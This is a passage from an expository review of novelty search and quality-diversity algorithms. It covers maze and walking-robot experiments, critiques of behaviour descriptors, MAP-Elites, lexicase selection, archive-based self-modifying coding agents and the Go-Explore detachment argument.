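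Lehman and Stanley had themselves found that novelty search could work with a small archive. When they limited the archive to the 250 most recent entries, the search solved the hard map in all 40 runs, after 38,324 robots on average. In mazes, most of the benefit seems to come from rewarding robots for behaving differently from their contemporaries. A long record of past behaviors and a gradual increase in complexity may help, but the search can succeed without them.

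### Learning to walk

Lehman and Stanley also tried novelty search on a harder problem, because a maze seems naturally suited to a method that spreads robots across a floor. They simulated a two-legged robot that had to walk as far as it could in 15 seconds, and the test ended early if it fell. Each hip moved in two directions and each knee in one. The network that controlled the joints received only two signals, which indicated whether each foot was touching the ground. It had no information about the angles of the joints or which way the robot was leaning.

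Distance travelled is a misleading score for a walker early on, though it is the obvious one. Nearly all the first networks fall over, and the ones that get furthest do so by falling forwards. A network that swings its legs back and forth has the beginnings of a walk, but it may fall sooner and score less. Novelty search rewards falling in a new way, and once it has used up the easy ways to fall, it rewards staying upright because that behaviour is new.

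The behaviour descriptor for this task recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second, so it could distinguish two walks that ended in the same place. In 50 runs of each method, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for search that rewarded distance. The best walker covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with search that rewarded distance. Only three of the 50 runs that rewarded distance produced a walker that passed four metres. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait.

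This comparison is less clean than the one in the maze because the novelty score used the robot's position at every second, whereas the distance score used only its final position. Lehman and Stanley argue that they couldn't have added the timing to the distance score without favouring a particular style of walking. That is reasonable, but the novelty score still used more information.

The descriptor also favoured distance indirectly. Lehman and Stanley squared each offset from the starting point to match the squared distance score, so the difference between walking four metres and five counts as 25 − 16 = 9, while the difference between standing still and walking one metre counts as 1. The program squared these differences again when it compared two robots, giving 81 and 1. A robot that went slightly further than the best earlier walkers would therefore look extremely novel. So Lehman and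 Stanley slightly overstate their case when they describe novelty search as ignorant of the objective here. Still, this bias can't by itself explain why novelty search did better, because the method it beat rewarded distance directly.

### A test with swarms

Of the several follow-up studies that Lehman and Stanley describe as independent, one was their own and Stanley co-wrote another, *How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn* by Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues (2009). *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), by Gomes, Urbano and Christensen in Lisbon, is a more useful check. They evolved controllers for groups of simulated robots, with 30 runs for each method.

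In one task, five robots shared a charging station that could hold only one at a time. A full battery lasted 100 to 200 seconds, depending on how fast the robot drove, and each test lasted 250 seconds, so a robot that never recharged would die. The fitness score depended mostly on how many robots survived, with a small bonus for average energy.

Search that followed this score came close to the maximum in 10 runs, but in another 10 it never found a controller that reliably kept even one robot alive. In some of the failures, the robots learned to sit almost still, which saved energy and raised the score slightly but made them less likely to find the charging station. In others, one robot found the station and stayed there while the rest died. Unlike Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, this task was not designed around a dead end. The score looked sensible, and its small energy bonus was meant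 to guide the search before any robots survived.

Novelty search consistently found controllers that kept four or five robots alive. Its descriptor consisted of the number of survivors and the average energy of the living robots, almost the same quantities as the score, so it captured much of what mattered in the task. Unlike a search guided by the score, novelty search rewarded unusual combinations of the two, including bad ones.

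In Gomes and colleagues' other task, seven robots had to gather in one place, and the score was a good guide. Novelty search only matched the score-driven search, though it improved faster in the early generations. It also found different solutions. In some of them, the robots first drove to the walls, which spread them out and would have lowered their score at that point, and then used the walls to find one another. Gomes and colleagues sorted all the controllers by how the distance between the robots changed over time. Two of the successful patterns involved spreading out first. They made up 5.4% of the controllers that novelty search tried, but only 0.3% of those that the score-driven search tried. The score-driven search mostly missed these stepping stones, although missing them did no harm in this task.

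Novelty search also tends to find smaller networks. On the medium maze, its solutions averaged 24.6 connections, against 66.7 for search by closeness to the goal, and its walkers averaged 87.5, against 272.9. Lehman and Stanley take this as a sign that novelty search increases complexity more efficiently. Run length could explain at least part of the gap in the maze, because NEAT keeps adding connections as it runs, and search by closeness to the goal ran three times as long before it succeeded.

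The gathering task allows a fairer comparison because Gomes and colleagues report when each network appeared. With novelty search, the smallest networks to score at least 0.80 appeared around generation 41 and had 77.3 neurons and connections on average. With score-driven search, the smallest networks to reach even 0.75 appeared around generation 42 and had 79.1 on average. Both searches started from networks with 71 neurons and connections. Novelty search therefore seems to produce smaller networks in about the same number of generations, but the difference is far smaller than the maze figures suggest.

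### What Lehman and Stanley claimed

Lehman and Stanley end both papers with the advice that to achieve your highest goals you must be "willing to abandon them". They are more careful in the discussion in the 2011 paper, where they write that it would be a mistake to conclude that novelty search is better than search guided by an objective. They claim that objectives are only one possible source of guidance, and that the field had relied on them almost exclusively. They also report that novelty search did badly in an open version of the hard maze that let robots wander off outside.

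They also acknowledge that novelty search does not reward improving a solution once it has found one. In the maze, it would keep breeding robots that stop in slightly different places, and a robot that reached the goal would soon score no higher than one that stopped anywhere else. They therefore expect objectives to remain useful for refining what novelty search finds. Mouret's experiment in *Novelty-based Multiobjectivization* supports this. Rewarding novelty and fitness together fine-tuned the robots' behaviour better than rewarding novelty alone, and took about as many generations.

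## The objection that novelty helps only in some behaviour spaces

Whoever sets up a novelty search has to choose a behaviour descriptor, and critics argue that a good choice steers the search towards the goal, as an objective function would. Lehman and Stanley described each maze robot by where it stopped, because the task was to stop in a particular place. A search that rewarded differences in average speed or in the number of left turns might have produced endless variety without getting near the goal.

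The objection can't fully explain novelty search's success in the enclosed maze, because novelty search used less information there than the method it beat. The distance score requires the robot's stopping place and the location of the goal, whereas the novelty score requires only the stopping place. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, describe the difference as knowing which features of behaviour affect success without knowing how they affect it, which is still a lot to know about an unsolved problem.

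### Removing walls and changing descriptors

Lehman and Stanley tested how much novelty search depends on its surroundings by removing two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive away into empty space. With the same descriptor, novelty search had solved the enclosed maze in 39 of 40 runs, but it solved the open one in only 5 of 100. Search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved the open maze in 2 of 100 runs, and the difference between the two methods was not significant.

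In the enclosed maze, a robot can reach new places only by learning to avoid walls, and that skill also takes it to the goal. Leaving at a slightly different angle is enough in the open maze. So the descriptor worked well only with the walls in place. Lehman and Stanley expect similar trouble in pattern classification, where a program sorts inputs into categories, because nothing like walls or physics limits how it can sort them.

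Cuccu and Gomez reported a related result in 2011, on a task in which a robot pushes a box and the range of possible solutions is much larger than in a small maze. The task was deceptive, yet novelty alone did no better than fitness alone. As Gomes and colleagues recount, a weighted sum of the two beat both. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper, gives the formula as

score = (1 − w) · fitness + w · novelty,

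and reports that weights between 0.4 and 0.9 worked best. This is one task, but it shows that a deceptive score doesn't guarantee that novelty search will win.

Lehman and Stanley's other experiments kept the walls and changed the descriptor. In the most detailed version, the program recorded each robot's position 200 times during a run, which gave a descriptor of 400 numbers. The search still solved the hard maze about as quickly as before, although critics would expect it to stall on variations of the same route.

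They also made the descriptor coarser by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, the coarsest with four squares, and ran each 40 times. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. The four-by-four grid was the slowest. It took 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as with exact positions.

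Performance fell most when the descriptor was the fitness score itself. The program then rewarded robots for stopping at an unusual distance from the goal, whether near or far. It still succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, compared with three or four when it rewarded closeness to the goal.

The number of behaviours can't explain these results. A four-by-four grid distinguishes only 16 behaviours, while the distance to the goal can take a huge number of values, yet the grid worked far better. The grid merges robots that stopped near one another, whereas distance merges all the robots on a circle around the goal, so a robot in a dead end can look identical to one halfway along the correct route. Once the archive contains the robot in the dead end, the other gets a lower novelty score, and the program is less likely to breed from it.

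### When merging behaviours does harm

Lehman and Stanley conclude that merging behaviours is harmful when it hides stepping stones. Kistemaker and Whiteson object that this leaves "stepping stone" undefined, and they propose measuring *descendant fitness probability*, the chance that a candidate's descendants will have a given fitness after a given number of generations of mutation. A descriptor can safely merge two candidates if their descendants have the same prospects; otherwise, it may hide the more promising candidate. Merging saves effort only if the search would otherwise have treated the two as very different, because novelty search already gives little reward to near-copies.

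They tested this on a 100-by-100 grid. Each candidate is a point that starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. Each mutation moves it by up to three squares in each direction. With the point's position as the descriptor, novelty search took 63,440 evaluations on average over 70 runs.

Kistemaker and Whiteson then "folded" the grid along the diagonal from start to goal, so that each square counted as the same behaviour as its mirror image. Mirror images across this diagonal are equally far from the goal and have the same prospects of reaching it. The average fell to 27,427. When they folded the grid along the other diagonal instead, only 6 of 70 runs reached the goal within two million evaluations. Both folds leave the same number of behaviours, but the second matches the goal with the starting corner, so a candidate that reaches the goal counts as the same behaviour as one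 that never left the start.

The same grid shows how irrelevant detail can hurt. Kistemaker and Whiteson gave each candidate three extra points that did not affect success. When the descriptor included them, 29 of 70 runs failed. The maze result with 400 numbers may differ because those numbers added very little variety. A robot's position at one moment is a good guide to its position at the next, whereas the extra points moved independently.

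Lehman and Stanley had instead credited NEAT's progression from simple networks to complex ones. To compare the two explanations, Kistemaker and Whiteson ran novelty search using either the robot's final position alone or eight positions along its route as the behaviour descriptor. The two descriptors did equally well in the hard maze, where the eight positions were highly correlated, but the final position alone worked better in the medium maze, where the correlation was lower. These results fit Kistemaker and Whiteson's explanation but don't rule out Lehman and Stanley's.

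A third, star-shaped maze did not fit the pattern. Its correlation was only slightly higher than the medium maze's, but using the final position alone made the search much slower. Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that its narrow corridors were the cause. Many robots got stuck in them and ended in nearly the same place after taking quite different routes, and the route may have affected what their offspring could do.

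Their grid also helps explain why coarse squares slow a search. Merging neighbouring squares never helped, and it began to hurt once the merged squares were too large for a mutation to cross easily. Inside a large square all candidates look alike, so the search wanders at random until a candidate happens to cross the edge.

Kistemaker and Whiteson's version of descendant fitness probability covers only mutation, not the mixing of genomes or the makeup of the population. The measure is also impossible to compute for a realistic problem, and anyone who could compute it would already know which candidates were best. So it explains why a descriptor worked but is little help in choosing one. They concede that finding a good descriptor "may be as difficult as solving the optimization problem itself".

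### Sixty million behaviours in the ten-block trap

In *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*, Velez and Clune (2014) answer the worry that novelty search will get lost by pointing out that designers usually give the behaviour space only a few dimensions. The ten-block trap function from earlier shows how much a descriptor can reduce the number of possibilities. The function has 2⁵⁰ possible strings, about 1.1 quadrillion. If the descriptor is the number of ones in each block, every block has six possible counts, so there are 6¹⁰ behaviours, or about 60 million.

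A steepest-ascent climb tests roughly 1,000 strings and succeeds about once in 19 million tries, so it needs more than 18 billion evaluations on average. A program that could pick behaviours uniformly at random would need about 60 million, some 300 times fewer. Only one string has five ones in every block, so picking that behaviour would always produce that string.

Novelty search can't pick behaviours directly, so it could take more or less searching than that. It could take less because a typical random string is about 25 flips from the answer, and the search need not visit the other behaviours first. It could take more because most blocks in a random string have two or three ones, and mutation keeps pulling candidates back towards those counts. The amount of searching depends on how easily mutation leads from one behaviour to the next and on where the answer lies.

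Suppose a coarser descriptor records only the total number of ones, which leaves 51 behaviours. These form a line with the answer at one end, and a string with more ones than any earlier string is always new. A program that kept breeding from the string with the most ones, flipping one random bit each time, would get from 25 ones to 50 in about 190 tries on average. Novelty search would also explore towards the all-zeros end, but the problem is now easy.

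Now suppose the answer is a secret string with 25 ones, two or three in each block, and the score counts how many bits in each block agree with it. For a hill climber nothing has changed, because the score is exactly as misleading as before. For novelty search nearly everything has changed:

| What the descriptor counts | The answer | Behaviours | Strings that look the same as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
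| Ones in each block | All ones | 60 million | 1 |
| Ones in the whole string | All ones | 51 | 1 |
| Ones in each block | Secret string | 60 million | 10 billion |
| Ones in the whole string | Secret string | 51 | 126 trillion |

With the secret string, even a program that sampled the 60 million behaviours uniformly would do worse than one that picked strings at random. It would spend most of its time on rare combinations of counts, and when it hit the right combination, it would still have to find one string among 10 billion.

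The critics are right about this problem. Counting ones helps only because the answer happens to be all ones, even though it looks like a neutral descriptor. The maze is a fairer case for novelty search, because the final position would be a sensible descriptor wherever the goal was.

### Uniform sampling and the hidden objective

In *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, Doncieux and colleagues (2019) argue that novelty search, if run for long enough, behaves as if it sampled behaviours uniformly at random. They support this with a model checked against a classic novelty search experiment, so it is not guaranteed to hold for every task.

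This is useful because a program can pick a random genome but not a random behaviour, and random genomes tend to produce the same few behaviours. *A substrate-independent framework to characterize reservoir computers* compares novelty search with random search. A reservoir computer uses the activity of a fixed, complicated system, such as a randomly wired network, and trains only the part that reads it out. Novelty search spread further than random search in every dimension of the behaviour space, for networks of 25, 50, 100 and 200 nodes. Both searches used the same descriptor and the same number of evaluations, so the descriptor alone can't explain the difference.

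Uniform sampling is also wasteful, since the program samples useless behaviours as often as useful ones. If the goal takes up a thousandth of the space the search can reach, about one sample in a thousand will hit it. Removing the maze's outer walls leaves the goal the same size but adds a vast empty area, which would explain why novelty search did so badly there. But the model describes the long run, and a search may find the goal or run out of time well before its samples are evenly spread.

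Whether a spread of candidates is uniform also depends on how the designer scales the descriptor. Lehman and Stanley squared the distances their walking robot covered, so a search that spread its candidates evenly on that scale would put far more of them among the good walkers. A designer can therefore build a preference into a descriptor without writing down an objective.

Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, goes further and argues that novelty search has an objective of its own, which concerns the archive rather than individual candidates. The objective is to spread the archive over the whole space while keeping its entries apart. Wiegand takes the definitions from the theory of nearest neighbours. An archive is an *ε-cover* if every point in the space is within ε of some entry, and an *ε-packing* if any two entries are more than 2ε apart. The ideal archive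 is both, with no large gaps and no near-duplicates.

The evidence for this comes from experiments, not a proof. Wiegand's candidates were lists of five unbounded numbers, and each setting had 50 runs of 500 generations. In all seven population settings, the measure of packing overtook the measure of cover before the runs ended. Wiegand interprets this as convergence, meaning the archive keeps growing but no longer reaches new parts of the space. The search took longer to converge without a separate population.

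The experiment is weaker than the idea behind it. Wiegand measured distances between genomes rather than behaviours, which leaves out the feature that Lehman and Stanley consider essential. Wiegand also defines packing so that it depends on the two archive entries that are closest together, but the experiment uses half the distance between the two that are furthest apart. That measures how widely the archive has spread, so it is hard to say what the crossing point means.

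Even if Wiegand is right, filling the space is a different objective from reaching the goal. The argument casts doubt on the claim that novelty search will keep discovering new things forever, but it doesn't undermine the maze results, where filling a small space was enough.

### Discarding useless behaviour

Lehman and Stanley's answer to the open maze was *minimal-criteria novelty search*, which rewards novelty only among candidates that pass a basic test and gives the rest a novelty score of zero. In the open maze, an obvious test would be whether the robot stopped inside the original boundary. They took the idea from natural evolution, where organisms can live in very different ways as long as they reproduce.

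Gomes and colleagues report that this method found solutions more consistently in two maze tasks than either plain novelty search or fitness-guided search. But it needs more knowledge of the task, and a strict test can rule out useful stepping stones. If no candidate in the first population passes, every candidate scores zero and the search is random, so the designer may have to evolve a suitable starting candidate by other means. Even then, many mutations may produce offspring that fail the test and waste evaluations.

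Gomes and colleagues developed a version of novelty search that requires candidates to reach a minimum fitness, which starts low and gradually rises. They tried it on their swarm robots because some descriptors for the charging task had allowed too many irrelevant behaviours, and found that it could improve on plain novelty search. Because the minimum depends on the objective function, it brings back some risk of deception. The program doesn't favour the highest scorers among the candidates that pass, but a stepping stone with a very low score will still be lost once the minimum rises above that score.

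Using minimal criteria thus means conceding part of the critics' point, because the designer has to supply some knowledge of what is useless. This can be much less than knowing which candidates are closest to a solution. For example, a designer who doesn't know the way through a maze can still tell that a robot has left it.

Another reply is to let a program learn the descriptor. A neural network can compress recordings of behaviour into a few numbers that the search can compare. Lehman and Stanley also mention a universal measure of difference, based on algorithmic information theory, that Faustino Gomez proposed in 2009. Roughly, two behaviours are similar if a record of one helps describe the other more briefly. Neither approach requires the designer to list the features that matter.

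Features that vary a lot aren't always the ones that matter. In the open maze, a network trained on the robots' stopping places would learn to describe the empty area outside very well, because most of the variation would be there. Learned summaries can still beat hand-made ones, as they did for the count bonus in Solaris.

*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* describes a novelty search for 100 text prompts that were far apart in meaning. Over 2,000 rounds, the average distance between near neighbours rose from 0.63 to 0.75. One of the resulting prompts is about eight weary travellers, and another is about a book with exactly eight pages. Two examples prove little, but they show how texts can be far apart on a learned measure and still share a detail a reader would notice at once, in this case the number eight.

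### Separating the descriptor from the search

Kistemaker and Whiteson changed the descriptor while keeping the search method fixed, and the reservoir experiment did the reverse. A better test would vary both and stop the designer from fitting the descriptor to the answer.

One group of researchers could choose descriptors for a set of environments without being told the goals. A second group would then place many goals in each environment, including some in places that the descriptors distinguish poorly. The researchers would test every descriptor with several search methods on the same budget: novelty search, random genomes, evolution with random selection, and a program that keeps one candidate for each kind of behaviour but picks parents from among them at random. That last program would use the same descriptor as novelty search and have a similar memory, but it would not reward unusual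 behaviour. The baseline would be search that rewards closeness to the goal.

If novelty search beat the other methods with most descriptors, including mediocre ones, the gains would be due to the reward for novelty. If the random-parent program did as well as novelty search whenever the descriptor was good, the gains would be due to the descriptor and the stored candidates. If descriptors chosen without knowledge of the goal rarely helped any method, the critics would be right that the designer had been supplying the answer. The researchers would also need to measure variety with features that none of the descriptors used, since novelty search will almost always score well on the measure it was built to increase.

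## The case for rewarding quality and diversity together

Novelty search rewards new behaviours regardless of their quality, while search guided by an objective discards behaviours that score poorly. *Quality-diversity* methods keep the objective but let each result compete only with others that behave similarly. A result that behaves in a new way can therefore survive despite a poor score, and the search can build on it later.

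Lehman and Stanley proposed the first such method, *novelty search with local competition*, in 2011. They argued, as Mouret and Clune (2015) retell it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, that ranking every creature by speed is like making butterflies and bacteria race against bears and badgers. The method scores each candidate on its novelty and on the share of its nearest neighbours in behaviour that have lower fitness. It then favours candidates that no rival beats on both scores, so a slow creature can still leave offspring if it is fast compared with creatures that behave similarly.

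### One winner for each kind of behaviour

Mouret and Clune's own method, MAP-Elites, is simpler. The user chooses a score and a few features of behaviour, then divides each feature into ranges, which produces a grid of bins. If the score is a robot's speed and the features are its height and weight, the program looks for the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight. It works like this:

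1. Create some random candidates and put each in the bin that matches its behaviour, keeping only the best in each bin.
2. Pick a filled bin at random, with an equal chance for each.
3. Copy the candidate in that bin and mutate the copy.
4. Test the child to find its score and its behaviour.
5. If the child's bin is empty, store the child there. Otherwise keep whichever of the two scores higher and discard the other.
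6. Go back to step 2.

The archive is the whole population. Variety builds up without any extra reward for unusual behaviour, because a filled bin never becomes empty again.

The robot stuck in the dead end with a score of 280 shows how this works. Hill climbing rejected the network that backed out because it scored only 180. Suppose the maze has two rows of three squares, each square is a bin, and a wall separates the rows except for a gap at the left. The goal is at the top right, and the dead end is just below it, across the wall. The archive starts with only the robot in the dead end.

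| Child | Its parent | Where the child stops | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bottom right, 280 | Bottom middle | 180 | Fills an empty bin |
| 2 | Bottom right, 280 | Bottom right | 284 | Replaces the 280 |
| 3 | Bottom middle, 180 | Bottom middle | 165 | Discarded |
| 4 | Bottom middle, 180 | Bottom left | 98 | Fills an empty bin |
| 5 | Bottom left, 98 | Top left | 96 | Fills an empty bin |
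| 6 | Top left, 96 | Top middle | 198 | Fills an empty bin |
| 7 | Top middle, 198 | Top right | 298 | Reaches the goal |

The robots in the two left-hand squares have the lowest scores in the archive, yet the robot that reached the goal descends from both. A program that ranked all its robots together would have dropped those two first. This sequence involves more luck than a real run, in which many more children would land in filled squares and lose to the robots already there.

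### Comparisons with plain fitness and plain novelty

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to decide whether certain patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel image. MAP-Elites sorted the networks into bins by how much wiring they used and how modular they were, meaning how cleanly they divided into separate parts. Mouret and Clune compared it with a standard evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling, running each method 20 times with the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites did best on every measure, including the quality of the single best network, which was the only thing the standard algorithm optimized.

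Most of the winning networks had parents from nearby bins. But when Mouret and Clune traced the full ancestry of four winners, the lineages passed through distant parts of the grid, as expected from the stepping-stone argument. Four is a small sample, and they called the paper a preliminary draft and said they intended to redo its experiments.

In a larger comparison, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, tested 15 versions of the search methods on three mazes, with 20 runs of each combination. The two harder mazes had several routes to the goal and a series of dead ends. Some versions described a robot by where it stopped, others by the compass direction it mostly faced during each fifth of the run, and a few by both. Describing a robot by compass directions allows 4⁵ = 1,024 behaviours and has little to do with reaching the goal.

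In the harder mazes, every method that used the stopping place got further than search that rewarded closeness to the goal. But local competition had no clear advantage over plain novelty search. It did better in the hardest maze, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.093).

With direction as the only descriptor, every method did worse than search that rewarded closeness to the goal. In the hardest maze, only one of these methods found any solutions, and it found two in 20 runs. So the choice of descriptor matters as much for these methods as it does for plain novelty search.

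Local competition also leaves some deception, because the program still follows the score inside each bin. In three runs on the easiest maze, MAP-Elites filled all 1,024 direction bins, but many held robots that only drove around inside the main dead end. Pugh and colleagues gave each bin a second slot, which a lower-scoring robot had a 30% chance of taking. When the bins recorded where robots stopped, this change took MAP-Elites significantly further in both harder mazes, so the standard rule had probably been discarding useful stepping stones.

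The case for bringing back the objective is stronger when the user wants a collection of good results. In the easiest maze, where the aim was to find a good robot for each pattern of directions, local competition among robots with similar directions came close to the maximum score, while novelty search using the same descriptor was among the worst methods. In the harder mazes, the most reliable method rewarded robots for stopping in new places and also made robots with similar directions compete.

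### What runtime theory can guarantee

Experiments don't establish how far these results extend to other problems. For some simple problems, mathematicians can instead prove how long a search will take on average.

Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, studied MAP-Elites on strings of n bits, with one bin for each possible number of ones. They proved that the expected time to fill every bin grows no faster than n² log n, whatever function is used to score the strings. This bound also covers the time to solve the ten-block trap, because the answer, a string of 50 ones, is the only string in its bin.

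The average is easy to calculate if each mutation flips exactly one random bit. Suppose the archive starts with only the string of 50 zeros, the worst possible place. Once it has strings with 0 to j ones, the program can fill the next bin only by picking the string with j ones, which has a chance of 1/(j + 1), and flipping one of its zeros, which has a chance of (50 − j)/50. The expected number of children is therefore

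50 · [1/50 + 2/49 + 3/48 + … + 50/1],

or about 9,000, against more than 18 billion evaluations for steepest ascent.

As with novelty search, the result depends on the answer being all ones. Bossek and Sudholt warn that their guarantee for scores that depend only on the number of ones isn't robust, because swapping the meaning of zero and one at some positions would invalidate the proof. They also point out that the middle bin covers a vast number of strings, so the score can be deceptive inside that bin and finding its best string can take exponentially long.

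In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) compared MAP-Elites with an evolutionary algorithm that can hold the same number of candidates but replaces its worst one whenever it finds a better one. One of their problems is to maximize total value by choosing at most k of n items, when extra items never lower the total but have diminishing returns. With one bin for each number of items, MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible value in an expected time of order n²(log n + k). They also proved that, on a test case from earlier work, the other algorithm needs exponential time on average to get much beyond half of the best possible value.

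That case is easier to picture as a town where 21 avenues each cross 39 streets. The program can choose 21 roads, and it scores a point for every crossing on a chosen road. Choosing all the avenues covers all 819 crossings. Choosing 21 streets covers only 441, and small changes don't improve the score. Swapping one or two of the streets for avenues lowers it to 439, and swapping three brings it back to 441. The program has to swap four at once to raise the score, to 445.

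MAP-Elites escapes because it also stores the best choice for each number of roads. The best single road is an avenue, which covers only 39 crossings, but adding one avenue at a time eventually covers all 819. An algorithm that ranked all its choices together would drop that single avenue once it had enough higher-scoring choices.

The theorem is narrower than it sounds, because the exponential time is an average that the proof derives from runs with extremely unlucky starting populations. The chance of such a start shrinks exponentially as the problem grows, but the time needed to escape grows even faster, so these rare runs dominate the average, and a typical run could still be quick. The proof for MAP-Elites also relies on showing that it can follow the path of a greedy algorithm, which adds the most valuable remaining item at each step and has the same 63% guarantee without an archive.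 Qian and colleagues prove a similar contrast for *set cover*, the problem of covering a collection of elements at the lowest cost, again with bins that suit the problem.

The known guarantees for MAP-Elites also match those for an algorithm that has no grid and treats the descriptor as a second objective. So, at least on the problems these guarantees cover, a search could get the same benefit by adding objectives.

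### Splitting the objective instead

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, tried this without a descriptor. They split the objective into parts and chose parents by *lexicase selection*. For each new parent, the program shuffles the parts and keeps only the candidates that do best on the first. Among those, it keeps only the best on the second, and so on until one candidate is left or the parts run out.

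One of their tasks was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit all 64 squares of the board exactly once. The score is the number of squares it visits before it breaks a rule. This score is deceptive because a tour that misses one square may need almost entirely different moves to include it. Suppose the program scores each quarter of the board separately. One tour visits 12, 12, 11 and 11 squares in the four quarters, and another visits 16, 6, 2 and 1. The second tour visits only 25 squares in total, compared with 46 for the first. But if these are the only two candidates, the second tour becomes the parent whenever the first quarter comes first in the shuffle, which happens one time in four.

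Boldi and colleagues ran each method ten times. With the board split into 16 or 64 parts, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites. In a deceptive maze, lexicase selection reached the goal sooner than MAP-Elites, while the same method with an undivided score never reached it. Lexicase selection also did better than MAP-Elites in that maze at finding good robots for many different stopping places, even though only MAP-Elites sorted its archive by stopping place.

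These results show that a search can escape deception without measuring how different its candidates are, but splitting a maze score by location still relies on the designer knowing that location matters. Better evidence that a search can do without such knowledge comes from a version that split the score by time, adding up the progress in each part of the run separately. This version needs no map and worked about as well in the deceptive maze. The knight's tour is a weaker test, because MAP-Elites sorted tours by the square where they ended, which has little to do with the rest of the tour.

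Lexicase selection was less dependable when the task was not deceptive and the aim was to reach every part of the maze using little energy. It covered the maze well when the score was split by location into 64 parts, but MAP-Elites generally explored better than the other versions of lexicase selection.

Boldi (now Bahlous-Boldi) and Spector have since returned to measuring diversity directly. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new form of local competition for behaviour spaces where the MAP-Elites grid works badly, such as those with gaps, complicated shapes, many dimensions or, like the maze without its outer walls, no outer limit.

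### Archives of coding agents

Some recent systems use archives to evolve computer programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent released in 2025, searches for new algorithms by having language models modify programs from a database of earlier attempts. *DEI* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to programs that compete inside a computer's memory. Its grid sorts programs by the share of memory they touch and by their length multiplied by their average lifespan.

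An archive can also work without bins. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software, and had it rewrite its own code. Each new version entered the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. Versions with high scores and few children were more likely to become parents, but every version in the archive had some chance.

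After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, up from 20.0% at the start. On a sample from Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

Without the archive, the system made very little progress on SWE-bench. That comparison exaggerates the value of stepping stones, because the system without the archive always modified its latest version, however bad. An ordinary hill climber would have gone back to the best version so far.

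In a fairer test, the system always modified its highest-scoring agent. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot, about two thirds of the full system's improvement on each. Letting lower-scoring agents become parents seems to account for the remaining third. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, so checking how much these figures vary by chance is slow.

A successor system also lets the agent rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Hyperagents* on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median of five runs for each version they evolved.

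| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Archive, but a fixed improvement procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |

The zeros probably overstate the archive's importance. The starting agent scored zero on the papers because it answered in the wrong format, so a version could score zero by failing to fix that, however well it could judge a paper. At least one run without the archive did much better, since the confidence interval for that version extends to 0.560. As in the earlier study, removing the archive also meant that every new agent replaced its predecessor, even if the new one was worse.

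The last row of the table shows that an archive was not enough by itself. In the robot task, the reward function had to get the robot to raise its body as high as possible. This task also had a dead end, standing tall, which scores well but not as well as jumping. The full system almost always found rewards that made the robot jump. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand also kept an archive, but it often got stuck on standing tall.

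## The Go-Explore account of why curious agents abandon promising frontiers

The self-modifying coding agents kept an archive of earlier versions, but a reinforcement learning agent usually has only a single neural network that training keeps changing. Ecoffet and colleagues argued in 2019 that this explains much of why curious agents fail in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. A bonus for new states gives an agent a reason to explore, but it doesn't record where the unexplored places are or provide a reliable way back to them.

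"Go-Explore: a New Approach for Hard-Exploration Problems" hypothesizes that curious agents abandon promising frontiers because of two problems. In *detachment*, the agent loses track of a frontier. In *derailment*, exploratory actions throw the agent off course as it tries to return to one. The paper introduces an algorithm, Go-Explore, to avoid both.

### Two mazes

Detachment and derailment both concern the *frontier*, the states at the edge of what the agent has explored, from which it can reach new ones. The bonus for a state falls with every visit, so Ecoffet and colleagues describe intrinsic reward as something an agent consumes. They use two imaginary mazes to show what can go wrong.

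The agent starts each episode between a west maze and an east maze. By chance it tries the west maze first. It gets a bonus for each new state, so it keeps going and learns to cross about half of the maze. But some of its actions are random, and eventually they take it into the east maze. Everything there is new, so the bonuses are larger than in the familiar half of the west maze, and the agent explores the east maze to the end.

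By then the agent's network may no longer produce the moves that cross the first half of the west maze. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training a network on new data alters the weights that older skills depended on. The path to the western frontier also offers almost no bonus, because the agent used up the bonuses along it the first time. The unexplored half of the maze still carries its full bonus, but the agent would have to find its way there from scratch, with less guidance than on its first visit.

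### How much forgetting it takes

A used-up path can't by itself keep an agent from returning to the frontier, because the new states beyond it still offer a reward. Take the count bonus β/√N with β set to 1. A corridor state that the agent has visited 10,000 times earns a bonus of 0.01, and a new state earns 1. Agents usually discount later rewards, but even with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a new state 200 steps away is still worth 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13.

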